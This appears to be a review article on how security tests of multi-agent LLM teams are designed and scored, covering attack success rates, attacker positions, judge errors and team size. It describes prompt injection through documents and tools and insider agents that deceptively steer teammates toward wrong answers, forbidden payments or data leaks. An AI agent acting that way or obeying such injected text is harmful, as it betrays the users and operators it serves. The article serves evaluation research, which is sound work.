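# Multi-agent security evaluations: how team size, division of work and attacker position change measured vulnerability

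## What is a multi-agent security evaluation?

A multi-agent security evaluation is a test in which researchers attack a team of AI agents under set conditions and record how often the attack succeeds. An agent here is a language model that acts through tools and messages towards a goal. Besides producing text, it can look up an order, run a program or send a payment. A team, which researchers usually call a multi-agent system, is two or more agents that exchange messages or share state while they work on a task.

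The main result is usually an attack success rate (ASR), the share of eligible attempts in which a predefined harmful event occurs. Papers differ considerably in what they count as an attempt and as a harmful event. Careful studies also report benign performance, which is how often the team completes ordinary tasks when nobody attacks it. A team that refused every request would look perfectly secure if only its ASR were reported.

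Testing each agent alone does not show whether the team is safe. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, call security in these systems non-compositional, meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. One reason is that most existing frameworks let an agent act on another agent's message without any check, as He, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS*. An agent may therefore follow an instruction from a teammate that it would refuse from a stranger.

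In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) count as agents the participants that others can address separately and whose outputs can affect one another. The number of underlying models does not matter. Four copies of one model with separate roles and mailboxes count as four agents, while an agent that plans, criticises and verifies its own work in internal steps still counts as one.

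### The parts of a scenario

For example, a shop might handle refunds with four agents. The intake agent reads the customer's message, splits the request into parts, assigns them to the other agents and combines their answers, which makes it the team's orchestrator. The records agent looks up the order, the policy agent compares it with the shop's refund rules, and the payment agent can send money. In an ordinary case, a customer asks for £40 back for a kettle that arrived broken. The records agent finds the order, the policy agent approves the refund, and the payment agent sends the money.

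A designer has to specify at least ten things to turn this team into a security test: the number of agents, their roles, the topology, the memory, the tools, the task, the attacker's entry point, the attacker's goal, the number of rounds and the success check. One complete set of these choices is a scenario. Scenarios that share a kind of task and environment, such as refund handling, browser work or group debates, form a scenario family.

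The number of agents, their roles and their tools are hard to change one at a time. If the shop merges the policy and payment agents, the team shrinks to three, and the agent that judges a claim can now also send the money. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, had the same difficulty when they split a browser's controls among specialist agents. In the fullest split, one agent navigated, one filled in forms, one scrolled and one clicked, so adding an agent also narrowed what each could do. An agent with a narrow job often sees little of the overall request. The payment agent, for example, may see only an instruction from another agent to send £40.

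Topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. In a star, every message goes to or from one central agent. If this were the intake agent, the other three would never write to each other. In a chain, the case moves along a line from intake to records to policy to payment. A ring closes that line, so payment and intake can also exchange messages. In a mesh, or complete graph, every agent can write to every other. With four agents, the star and the chain each have three links, the ring has four and the mesh has six. The number of links grows fastest in a mesh, where *n* agents need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, or 28 for a team of eight.

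Papers define even these simple terms differently. *MASTER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a framework that builds and attacks teams automatically, defines a chain as a line in which each agent communicates with its immediate neighbours. In the chain that Hagag and colleagues tested, agents run in a fixed order and each receives the previous agent's output. Hostile text that enters at the payment agent could travel back to earlier agents in the first design but could not reach any other agent in the second.

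Memory determines how long a piece of text can affect the agents. If the four refund agents keep private notes, a false statement reaches only the agents that receive it in a message. If they all write to one case file, every agent that opens the file later will read the statement, perhaps after the conversation that produced it has ended. Hagag and colleagues vary memory as a separate setting, from private memory, to access to an agent's own earlier reasoning, to a full shared history.

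The measured attack success rate can depend heavily on the task and on the number of rounds, meaning how many times the agents exchange messages before the test ends. Testing the same attack on the same team, built on OpenAI's model GPT-4o, Zhu and colleagues recorded a success rate of 19.7 per cent after one round, 74.8 per cent after three and 77.1 per cent after eight. No model in their comparison went above 20 per cent in the first round, probably because only one of the five agents had acted by then.

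An evaluation must define the attacker's goal just as precisely. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the security of debating agents, separates four goals: a wrong final answer, an unauthorised read, an unauthorised write and a higher running cost. Against the refund team, an attacker might correspondingly try to get a valid claim rejected, open another customer's records, make a payment that the rules forbid, or cause an hour of unnecessary recalculation.

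The success check is the rule for deciding whether the goal was met. It could use the payment ledger, or it could use another language model's judgement of whether the transcript shows any harm. These two methods will give different results whenever the payment agent promises money but never sends it. A check can also miss harm other than the outcome it tests for. In one MADBench case, the task authorised only a change of address, and the injected text contained a request for a file that the agents had no permission to read. The debating team made an unauthorised payment, which did not happen when Liu and colleagues launched the same attack on a single agent. A check that covered only access to the file would have missed the payment, which was more serious.

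He et al. express this setup as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks a change *S* from a set Θ of permitted changes to maximise Evaluator(team, *Q*, *G*), where *Q* is the first request the team receives, *G* is the attacker's goal and *Evaluator* is the success check. The test's designer decides what Θ contains and how *Evaluator* scores the outcome, so the attack success rate depends on those decisions as well as on the agents.

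### Four kinds of attacker

Evaluations usually place the attacker in one of four positions. The position determines what the attacker can reach, what authority it has, and which participants are still honest.

A malicious user gives the team a harmful request through the normal input. In the refund example, a customer asks for money the shop does not owe. None of the agents or the documents they read are compromised. Hagag and colleagues test this kind of attacker, who supplies harmful instructions at the start and cannot alter the models or the system's code.

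In a prompt injection the customer may be entirely innocent. The hostile instructions sit in content that an agent reads during the work, say a delivery note in the order database, and the danger is that the records agent treats the note as a command. The route matters here. As Liu and colleagues describe it, text appended to the task itself goes directly to all the agents, while text that one agent finds in a file or a retrieved document reaches the rest only if that agent carries it into its own reply. (They call the first route direct prompt injection, so one label can cover both a poisoned request and a poisoned document.)

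An insider is a member of the team that works for the attacker. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines an insider that interacts with the team only as an ordinary member would, by reading what a member in its place would read, sending messages and declaring decisions. It also knows the other agents' instructions and has transcripts of past sessions. Because it has no access to the other agents' internal workings, and agents in a debate have no tools, it can influence them only by persuasion. In the refund team, a hostile payment agent could make a payment itself, but a hostile policy agent would have to persuade the payment agent to make it.

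The remaining attacker alters messages in transit. In the refund example, all four agents are honest, but the policy agent writes "refuse" and the payment agent receives "approve". The payment agent cannot distinguish this from a hostile policy agent, but the remedy is different. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a proposed defence for agent teams, discards the corrupted message and has the sender write it again, because isolating the apparent sender would remove an agent that did nothing wrong.

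Yang and colleagues use a similar division into external, user, member and infrastructure adversaries. Their infrastructure category covers more than message tampering, since it includes anyone who controls the coordinator, the message router or the shared store. They add that position alone does not determine what an attacker can do. Two insiders in the same position may have different tools, or only one may be able to change shared records, so an evaluation that reports only "one malicious agent" does not specify what the attacker could do.

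### Published set-ups side by side

There is no standard scenario. The default settings of three studies show how far apart designers can be.

| | Zhu and colleagues (MASTER) | Shi and colleagues (SAIGuard) | Ju and colleagues (debate test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Attacker | Hostile input, always given first to agent 0 | 3 attack instances, through agents or altered messages | 1 insider |
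| Topology | Chain, tree, star, ring, hierarchy or complete | Chain, tree, star or random | Every agent reads every other |
| Rounds | 8 | 1 initial round, then 3 more | 3 |
| Task | Generated workplace roles and tasks in 25 subdomains | Mathematics, exam questions, document questions and tool use | Multiple-choice exam questions |
| Main check | A language model judges whether the output is harmful | Depends on the task: a wrong answer, or a tool call that the attacker wanted | How many of the honest agents still answer correctly |

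Some of these choices come from earlier work. Shi and colleagues took the eight agents and three attack instances from earlier papers on defences, which makes their results comparable with those papers but doesn't show whether three attacks on a team of eight is a likely situation. In one experiment, they also tested teams of 20, 50 and 80 agents.

In MASTER, Zhu and colleagues always start the attack at agent 0. In the hierarchy, one of their six topologies, agent 0 is by definition the agent linked to all the others. Hierarchies had the highest average attack success rate and chains the lowest, which they attribute to the chain's lower connectivity. That may well be right, but agent 0 has far less reach at the end of a chain than at the head of a hierarchy. The comparison therefore changes the attacker's position along with the shape of the team and cannot separate their effects.

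Studies of "malicious agents in debate" vary in team size and in the share of agents that are hostile, so the four-agent debate with one insider is not a general default either. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) placed one adversary among three agents when they varied the number of rounds, and used two to six agents when they varied team size. The collusion test in MADBench has five agents, three of which work for the attacker. Across these debates, the hostile share runs from one sixth to three fifths.

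### When two evaluations disagree

The GPT-4o teams in MASTER had an attack success rate of 77.1 per cent after eight rounds. The undefended teams in SAIGuard, built on the smaller GPT-4o-mini, averaged 19.3 per cent under prompt injection. The two tests also differ in team size, rounds, task, attack and success check. Any of these could account for the gap, so the results don't show that the smaller model makes the safer team.

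Rates can be hard to compare even within one paper. The undefended SAIGuard teams all use the same model and are the same size, but their average rate ranges from 14.0 per cent for altered messages to 54.1 per cent for tool attacks. Shi and colleagues tested message tampering on multiple-choice questions and counted wrong answers. They tested tool attacks in an environment with working tools and counted the cases where an honest agent carried out the attacker's action. The task and what counted as a successful attack therefore changed along with the attacker.

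When two evaluations disagree, the agents may differ or the scenarios may, and finding out which requires a comparison that keeps most of the scenario fixed. Liu and colleagues run every MADBench task twice, once without an attack and once with one, using the same model settings, random seed, starting files and number of rounds. When the attacker is an insider, meaning one of the team's own agents, the closest equivalent is a neutral control, a run in which an ordinary agent takes the attacker's place, because removing the insider would also make the team smaller.

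A further comparison tests whether the team contributes to the failure. Yang and colleagues recommend removing the interaction and seeing what remains of the failure. For the refund shop, this means giving the payment agent the hostile text on its own. If it pays as often alone as in the team, the weakness belongs to the agent. If it pays more often in the team, the interaction has amplified the weakness, and if it pays only in the team, the combination has created it. Some failures, such as collusion between two agents, have no single-agent version to compare with.

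Hagag and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the team's design. Across browser, desktop and coding tasks, they keep the task prompts and scoring rules fixed and change only the architecture. Even there, changing an agent's role also changes which tools it can use, since a specialist may only be able to click while another agent can do everything.

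## What does an attack success rate count?

An attack success rate is a fraction:

ASR = attempts in which the harmful event occurs ÷ eligible attempts

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of adversarial testing of generative models, defines attack success rate the way most papers do. An evaluator marks the response to each query in a dataset as 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed, then divides the sum by the number of queries. This is simple for a chat model that gives one response per query. But a team of agents may produce dozens of messages and tool calls per request, so the evaluator has to decide which event counts as harm and which runs could have produced it.

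Suppose someone hides a hostile instruction in the refund shop's order database, and a tester runs the scenario 100 times. The records agent, the first agent to meet the instruction, reads it in 80 runs and passes it on in 40 of those. In 20 of those 40, the payment agent sends money that the rules forbid. The correct ASR depends on which runs are eligible. It is 20 per cent if all 100 runs are eligible, 25 per cent if only the 80 in which the attack reached an agent are eligible, and 50 per cent if only the 40 in which the records agent passed the instruction on are eligible.

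The table adds two hypothetical defences. A filter removes half of the hostile text before any agent reads it. A stricter payment agent refuses half of the forbidden payments it used to make.

| | No defence | Filter | Stricter payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Attack reaches the records agent | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Records agent passes it on | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Forbidden payment | 20 | 10 | 10 |
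| ASR over all runs | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| ASR over runs that reach an agent | 25% | 25% | 12.5% |
| ASR over runs passed on | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Both defences halve the losses, but a tester who used either of the narrower denominators would conclude that the filter did nothing. The shop's owner mostly needs the rate over all runs. The narrower rates are useful for finding where the team is weak.

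The tester must also decide whether runs that fail for other reasons are eligible. If ten harmless runs crash and the tester drops them, the attack success rate rises from 20 to 22 per cent. *Fig* (2026), a tool that generates multi-agent tests automatically, records completion, refusal, error and reaching the step limit as separate outcomes. It keeps failed runs in the record and does not rerun them.

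### Retries and the choice of event

Papers differ in how many tries they count as one attempt. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a study of attacks on Llama 2, an open chat model. The study reported an ASR of 31 per cent for an established method, which got one response per harmful request, and 89 per cent for its own new method, which got 392 and used a scoring model to pick the most promising. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of working on each try has a 98 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 tries.

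Chouldechova and colleagues then asked a Llama 2 model unmodified harmful questions 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers very random. For 83 per cent of the questions, at least one answer counted as a success, without any attack method. Counting the best of many tries is reasonable if the attacker can retry, as a customer who resubmits a refund claim can, but the resulting rate can't be compared with one based on a single try.

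The goal also has to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten political requests that another study had classed as prohibited, and found only one where answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

The choice of which events to count can reverse a comparison between single agents and teams. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often private data escaped in 1,000 healthcare, finance, legal and corporate scenarios. Single agents leaked data in their final output in 43.2 per cent of runs and teams in 27.2 per cent, which makes the teams look safer. When the count also included leaks through shared memory and messages between agents, the teams leaked in 68.9 per cent of runs.

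El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 68.9 per cent rate as 1.6 times the single-agent rate. However, their strict standard lets an agent share only the data that the task requires, and a single agent has no teammates to over-share with. They themselves call the final output the only fair basis for comparing teams with single agents. The 68.9 per cent is therefore good evidence that data is exposed inside teams, but rather poor evidence that teams leak more than single agents do.

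El Yagoubi and colleagues write that checking only final outputs misses 41.7 per cent of violations. That figure is the difference between 68.9 and 27.2 per cent, so it is a share of all runs, not of violations. Checking only final outputs misses about 61 per cent of the runs that leaked.

### What 44 evaluations report

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution is a security evaluation of multi-agent systems. Thirteen compute their own attack success rate (ASR), but they count different events as successes and calculate the rate over different units. Yang and colleagues suggest putting the unit in the name, as in per-run, per-message or per-agent ASR, and stating beside it what counts as a success.

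Basic facts about the teams are often missing. The audit found that 38 works reported the topology and 32 gave information about the models, but only 18 gave an exact number of agents. The other 26 are hard to use as evidence on team size.

Twenty-one of the works test a failure that could also occur in a single agent, such as obeying an instruction hidden in a document. Only six of these compare the team with a single agent. The other 15 show that the attack works on a team under the tested conditions, but they can't show that working as a team made the attack easier.

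Thirty-six works, including some of the same 21, study something with no meaningful single-agent version. In these, Yang and colleagues looked for a comparison that keeps the team but changes the relation being studied, for instance by cutting the link between two agents. They found such a comparison in 12 of the 36.

### What to compare the rate with

Without a single-agent run, a tester can easily blame the team for a weakness of the underlying model. In AgentLeak, El Yagoubi and colleagues measured 27.2 per cent for teams, but single agents did worse on the same measure. Without the single-agent result, the team figure would have looked like a harm caused by using teams. The comparison is unfair if the single agent has fewer tools than the team, because some harmful actions are then impossible for it.

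Measuring an insider's effect requires a neutral control, because teams also fail without an attacker. In one experiment by Ju and colleagues, four agents start at random positions on a line from 0 to 20 and have ten rounds to gather at one position. Three are honest, and the fourth is either the insider or, in the control runs, an ordinary agent. The honest agents reached agreement in 46 per cent of runs without an attack and in 14 per cent with the insider.

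The attacked teams failed in 86 per cent of runs and the control teams in 54 per cent, so the insider added 32 percentage points of failure. This means it prevented about 70 per cent of the agreements that would otherwise have occurred. A tester who had run only the attacked teams might have reported the full 86 per cent as the ASR. El Yagoubi and colleagues also include scenarios without an adversary, because agents can leak data simply by being too helpful.

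A control has to match the attacked run in everything except the attack, which is hard to achieve. *Fig* pairs attacked and control runs in 60 scenarios. In one, a sealed-bid auction, a player has 100 coins to bid on three items. The control rejects bids of 70, 70 and 0 because they add up to more than 100. The attacked version checks each bid separately, so the same bids pass. It also tells the player about the altered rules and replaces a model-run opponent with a scripted one. *Fig* acknowledges that the comparison measures the combined effect of all these changes. If the player exploits the loophole more often, the cause could be the loophole, the disclosure or the opponent.

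The remaining comparison is performance on ordinary tasks. Suppose a defence cuts forbidden payments from 20 to 10 in 100 attacked runs, and also cuts valid refunds from 96 to 48 in 100 ordinary ones. The team pays out half as often in both cases, so it has become no better at recognising attacks. An agent that can't operate the payment tool would also look secure. Hagag and colleagues use a standalone agent as the baseline for both ordinary and harmful tasks, and they score refusal and harm at separate stages.

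### Errors in the success check

Many evaluations leave the success check to a language model, known as the judge. If the judge makes mistakes, the reported rate will differ from the true one even in a very large test. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation for the simple case of one try per request:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it labels as successes.

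In their worked example, two systems have the same true success rate of 50 per cent and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both, yet the expected ASR is 46 per cent for one and 60 per cent for the other. The gap arises because the judge makes different errors on each system, which its overall accuracy does not show. These figures imply that it recognises 76 per cent of successes and misreads 16 per cent of failures as successes on the system that looks safer, compared with 90 and 30 per cent on the other.

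False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed. A judge that recognises 90 per cent of successes and misreads 10 per cent of failures would turn a true success rate of 20 per cent into a measured rate of 26 per cent, and a true rate of 2 per cent into 11.6 per cent, mostly false positives. A tester could then badly underrate a good defence.

Comparisons between team designs are especially prone to this problem because the design changes what the judge has to read. Eight agents usually produce a longer transcript than one, in a different format, which may change the judge's error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that measured ASRs fall as a model's output gets longer, plausibly because of judge errors. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack method.

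Studies disagree sharply about how accurate judges are in practice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judge models with human labels on 6,642 outputs from chat models under attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Attacks that generate thousands of candidate outputs benefited most from the judges' errors, because each extra output could be another false positive. In one comparison, the attack with the highest ASR had the lowest after the scores were corrected for these errors.

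The "slightly better than chance" result describes performance on a difficult subset of outputs. The human labellers saw only outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly. The result is also limited because none of the outputs came from a team of agents.

*ACIArena* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that spread through agent teams, reports a much better result. Its judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the majority of human annotators 98 per cent of the time on whether an attack had disrupted the team. Raw agreement can make a judge look more accurate than it is, though. If 95 per cent of attacks succeeded, a judge that always answered "success" would be right 95 per cent of the time.

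*INFUSE* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark, measures agreement among judges and human annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. On 219 agent transcripts, kappa was 0.918 between a committee of judges and the human consensus, and 0.851 among the human annotators. A single judge did worse and missed a substantial fraction of the compromises that humans had labelled.

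The disagreement probably arises because the judges had different tasks. Deciding whether an agent followed a particular injected instruction is a narrower task than deciding whether a text is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges deciding harmfulness, the harder task, could agree almost unanimously and still be wrong, so using a committee only partly solves the problem. For the refund shop, checking the payment ledger would be better than relying on a single judge or a committee.

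A fixed grading rule can also fail. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited their own earlier test of single agents with tools. In that test, four small open models had some tools with ordinary descriptions and some with poisoned text instructing the agent to forward confidential records. Attacks originally appeared to succeed only where there was poisoned text.

The grader, however, could see the label "poisoned" and recorded a success only when that label was present. If an agent used two tools exactly as its user had authorised, the grader could class the run as benign when the text was clean and as a successful attack when it was poisoned. Ahmed and Abbas rebuilt the grader without the label. Of 70 requests that the old version had classed as attack successes or hijack attempts, 58 were authorised and harmless. Three transfers of protected data remained, as did one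 unauthorised message that contained no protected data.

Their remedy is easy to apply elsewhere. The tester keeps the record of what the agent did, swaps the attack label and grades the record again. If the verdict changes, the grader is measuring the label as well as the behaviour. Passing this test doesn't prove that the grading rule is right. Two human reviewers who graded 96 of the requests without seeing the labels agreed with each other on all of them but differed from the new grader on four.

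The audit also shows how invalid runs affect the denominator. The grader could not interpret 84 of the 180 distinct requests, including all 45 given to a Mistral model. The lack of successful attacks recorded for that model is therefore not evidence that it would have resisted one. Among poisoned requests with enough tools for a data transfer, the transfer rate is 3 in 112 (2.7 per cent), or 3 in 60 (5 per cent) if invalid requests are excluded. Ahmed and Abbas caution against reading either kind of figure as a measure of safety.

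### Why repeated runs are not independent

The Ahmed and Abbas test contained 10,200 recorded runs but only 180 distinct requests, built from 15 tasks. The models ran without random sampling, so identical requests produced identical results. All three data transfers came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and from two scenario blocks, where a block is one model's attempts at one task under the clean text and both kinds of poisoned text. Two of the three transfers involved the same task with the hostile text in different places. Ahmed and Abbas treat the transfers as documented cases and decline to estimate a general attack rate from them, which seems right.

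Most evaluations do use random sampling, so their repeated runs differ, but the runs still share a task, a set of tools and usually the wording of the attack. Anything peculiar to that combination affects every run. For example, if the refund shop's policy agent has an ambiguous rule about broken kettles, ten runs of the kettle scenario mostly repeat a test of that rule.

Suppose the 100 runs in the earlier example consist of ten scenarios with ten runs each. The 20 forbidden payments could be spread evenly, two per scenario, or two scenarios could fail every time while the other eight never fail. The ASR is 20 per cent in both cases. If the tester leaves out one of the failing scenarios, the ASR stays at 20 per cent in the even case but drops to about 11 per cent in the concentrated one. If a scenario counts as broken when the attack succeeds in any of its ten runs, the share of broken scenarios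 is 100 per cent in the even case and 20 per cent in the concentrated one.

The usual margin of error assumes that runs are independent. For 20 successes in 100 runs, it is about 8 percentage points either way. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.3, 100 runs give about as much information as 27 independent ones. If every run of a scenario gives the same result, ρ is 1 and the 100 runs are equivalent to only ten. The margin then grows to roughly 25 points, and the usual formula becomes unreliable with so few cases. Adding scenarios therefore usually improves an estimate more than repeating the old ones.

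Shared conditions are useful, however, for comparing two teams. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), a study of agent teams that defend a perimeter against intruders, ran 900 episodes in its main experiment from only 30 random seeds. Episodes with the same seed and number of intruders have the same starting positions and the same compromised defender, so neither team has an easier start. The episodes diverge later as the models give different answers. The experiment provides 30 matched comparisons for any two teams facing the same number of intruders under the same network conditions.

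## Are larger teams easier to attack?

Whether a larger team is easier to attack depends mostly on what the extra agents do. An extra agent may raise the attack success rate by giving the attacker another way in, or lower it by adding a check that could stop an attack or another honest vote. The few experiments that vary team size disagree. In one, a team with a single insider did worse as it grew. In another, attacks on larger groups succeeded slightly less often.

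### Three simple models

Suppose every agent in the refund shop reads some outside material, each has a 5 per cent chance of obeying a hostile instruction hidden in it, and one obedient agent is enough to lose the money. With *n* agents and a chance *p* for each, the chance that at least one obeys is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In this model, the chance of a successful attack rises from 5 per cent for one agent to 18.5 per cent for four and 40.1 per cent for ten, so larger teams are much easier to attack.

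Larger teams are much harder to attack if a forbidden payment has to get past every agent in turn. If each agent lets through a share *r* of the bad requests it sees, the share that gets past all *n* agents is *r*ⁿ. For example, if each agent misses half, a single agent lets through 50 per cent and a line of four lets through 6.25 per cent.

Most real teams contain both kinds of agent. A shop with four agents that read outside material and one that checks payments would lose money in 9.3 per cent of runs (18.5 per cent × 50 per cent). A shop with ten readers and two checkers would lose money in 10.0 per cent. The attack success rate barely changes as the team grows from five agents to twelve, because the second checker offsets most of the large increase in risk from the six extra readers.

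The third model is a majority vote. One member is an insider who always votes for the wrong answer, and each honest agent is right 70 per cent of the time. A team of three reaches the right answer only if both honest agents are right, which happens in 49 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.7). Larger teams can still reach it when some honest agents are wrong. The table also gives the neutral control for each team size.

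| Team size | Vote is right, one insider | Vote is right, no insider | Loss due to the insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 78% | 29 points |
| 5 | 65% | 84% | 19 points |
| 7 | 74% | 87% | 13 points |

Larger teams are safer here only because the honest agents are usually right. If each were right 40 per cent of the time, the vote would be right in 16 per cent of cases with three agents and 18 per cent with five or seven.

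The models differ in how many agents the attacker has to win over. Adding agents helps the attacker if winning over any one of them is enough, but helps the defender if the attacker needs every agent in a line. Voting falls between these cases, and the effect of adding agents then depends on how good the honest agents are.

### Shared mistakes and persuasion

All three models assume that the agents make their mistakes independently, which is probably untrue of agents that run on the same language model and read the same text. In the extreme case, they all do the same thing. A request that gets past one checker then gets past all four, so 50 per cent still get through. Either all ten readers obey or none do, so the chance of a breach stays at 5 per cent, but a successful attack captures all ten. The honest voters are all right 70 per cent of the time, and so is the vote, whatever the team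 size. That is better than the independent result for teams of three and five, but worse for teams of seven.

There is some evidence that teams built from more varied models are harder to attack. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) drew their agents from a pool of different language models and enlarged the pool from two models to eight. They found that attacks succeeded less often as the pool grew, and they credit the diversity of the agents. That is plausible, but the attacker in this experiment could not see the honest agents' answers and had to simulate them. A more varied team is also harder to simulate, which may explain part of the drop.

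Agents that talk to each other can also change each other's answers. In *NetSafe*, an early study of how the shape of a team affects its safety, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) put one agent that spread misinformation into a star-shaped team of six. The team had to judge 153 simple factual statements. The five honest agents averaged 95 per cent accuracy before reading any messages and 67 per cent after ten rounds. On school mathematics problems, accuracy in the same kind of team fell only from 87 to 85 per cent, perhaps because an agent can check a calculation for itself.

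Even moderate persuasion can reverse the result of the voting model. Suppose the insider's arguments circulate more in a team of seven than in a team of three, and lower the accuracy of the larger team's honest agents from 70 to 50 per cent. The team of seven then votes correctly in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 49 per cent for a team of three whose honest agents are still 70 per cent accurate.

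Another problem with the checking model is that an extra agent may not check anything. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, argue that language-model agents take in every message as context without assessing whether it is reliable. Telling an agent to check may not be enough either. When they asked GPT-4o to rate messages for qualities such as factual accuracy and relevance, its ratings often failed to separate bad messages from good ones. A simple classifier did much better using a smaller model's attention patterns, meaning how much weight that model gives to different parts of its input. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, since they had trained it on other examples from the same dataset. Still, four agents told to check each other's messages may provide much less protection than four independent checks.

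### The Byzantine bound

Distributed computing has a well-known rule about team size. In the Byzantine generals problem, which Lamport, Shostak and Pease described in 1982, some participants are faulty and may tell different lies to different recipients. The honest participants must still reach the same decision. With *n* participants, of whom up to *f* are faulty, a protocol can guarantee this only if

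*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

A group therefore needs four members to tolerate one traitor, seven to tolerate two and ten to tolerate three.

Three agents are too few to reach agreement reliably if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the intake, policy and payment agents have to agree on a refund. The intake agent tells the payment agent "approve", but the policy agent reports that intake told it "refuse". Either the intake agent gave different answers or the policy agent is lying about what it heard, and the payment agent cannot tell which.

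The rule applies when all participants can contact one another directly, messages arrive within a known time, and nobody can sign a message to prove what the sender wrote. With unforgeable signatures, the honest participants can agree even if more than a third of the group is faulty. The rule doesn't guarantee that the agreed answer is correct. If all the honest agents have misread the refund policy in the same way, they can follow the protocol perfectly and agree on the wrong payment.

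The bound's most doubtful condition for teams of language models is that honest participants follow the protocol exactly. An honest agent that adopts the insider's answer and defends it has the same effect as a second traitor. A team of four with one insider satisfies the bound at the start, but once the insider persuades one colleague, the team would need seven members. The bound therefore does not guarantee that a team of four can withstand one insider.

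A trusted manager makes the problem easier. In the system Wang and colleagues tested, the agents send their answers only to a manager, so an insider can't tell different colleagues different things. Their proposed defence, SecMAS, has the manager choose the answer that most resembles a large subset of the others. Its mathematical guarantee requires at least 2*f* + 2 agents, where *f* is the number of attackers, so a group of ten can include four attackers, compared with three under the Byzantine bound. But the defence depends on the manager being secure, because an attacker who controlled it could ignore the agents' answers altogether.

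### What happened when researchers added agents

*Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that adding agents can make a team easier to attack. The researchers placed one insider in a team of equals that wrote code for short programming problems, discussed it for two rounds and voted on a final answer. The insider steered the discussion towards a slightly different problem from the one the user had set, so the team could produce sensible code for the wrong task. It never proposed anything openly harmful.

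Accuracy fell steadily as the team grew from two agents to six. It was 56 per cent with three agents, when the insider was a third of the team, and 31 per cent with six, when it was a sixth, so the insider's influence did not shrink with its share of the votes. In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues kept the team at three agents and varied the discussion from one round to four, and accuracy again fell as the discussion got longer. Both results are consistent with honest agents picking up the altered problem and passing it on.

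These figures cover only attacked teams, however, and a drop in accuracy is due to the insider only if ordinary teams of the same sizes don't show it. Six honest agents might be worse than three at agreeing on a piece of code. Another of the study's results suggests the opposite. When a defence removed suspected insiders from the coding teams, accuracy fell, and Xie and colleagues suggest that this was because fewer agents were left to do the work. If larger honest teams do write better code, the insider's effect grew by more than the drop from 56 to 31 per cent suggests. But the detector also made mistakes. In tests on exam questions with the same kind of insider, nearly one in five of the agents it flagged was honest, so accuracy on the coding task may have fallen because the defence removed good programmers.

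Yu and colleagues found a much smaller effect. When they added honest agents to a star-shaped team under attack, performance fell from 75.0 per cent to 74.9 and then 71.1. They write in their introduction that scaling up offers limited improvements in safety and could compromise it, but in their abstract they call larger systems more vulnerable. The introduction's wording fits these numbers better.

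The study's main measure is the average accuracy of the honest agents, so it leaves out the chief benefit of a larger team, which is a more accurate joint decision. In the voting model above, the average honest agent is right 70 per cent of the time whether the team has three members or seven, but the team's vote is more accurate with seven. The agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well behind the best available, and newer models may be harder to mislead about simple facts.

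Wang and colleagues obtained the opposite result with a different kind of team. A manager splits a task into parts and gives each part to whichever of four groups specialises in it. Every agent in the group answers separately, and the manager combines the answers. The attackers are all in one group and write their answers together to try to make the combined answer wrong. The tests used 100 tasks in each of five areas, including finance, law and healthcare.

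With one agent per group, the attack succeeded every time, because the manager had no other answer to use. With groups of 5, 10, 15 and 20 agents, of which a fifth were malicious, the attack success rate fell slightly as the groups grew. The difference between one agent and five is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the malicious share of the attacked group also fell from 100 per cent to 20 per cent.

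The manager's rule for combining answers mattered far more than adding ten agents. In groups of ten with two attackers, the attack produced a wrong result in 83 to 92 per cent of tasks, depending on the area, when the manager had several other models score each answer and took the highest-scoring one. When the manager used SecMAS, the attack produced a wrong result in at most 2 per cent of tasks. The attacker knew which rule the manager used in both cases.

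The agents in Xie and colleagues' teams read and build on each other's work, while those in Wang and colleagues' groups never see each other's answers. An insider can therefore persuade honest colleagues in the first study but only the manager in the second. This may well explain why larger teams were easier to attack in the first study and slightly harder in the second. The two studies also differ in task, models, attack and number of attackers, so the explanation needs a direct test, such as running the same teams at several sizes with and without discussion. Another insider study, using a consensus game, found no steady trend between four and eight honest agents.

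### A fixed number or a fixed share of attackers

Adding agents to a team always changes more than its size. It lowers the attackers' share of the team unless the number of attackers rises too. It also changes the number of messages and often the agents' roles, as when Hagag and colleagues gave each additional browser agent a narrower job.

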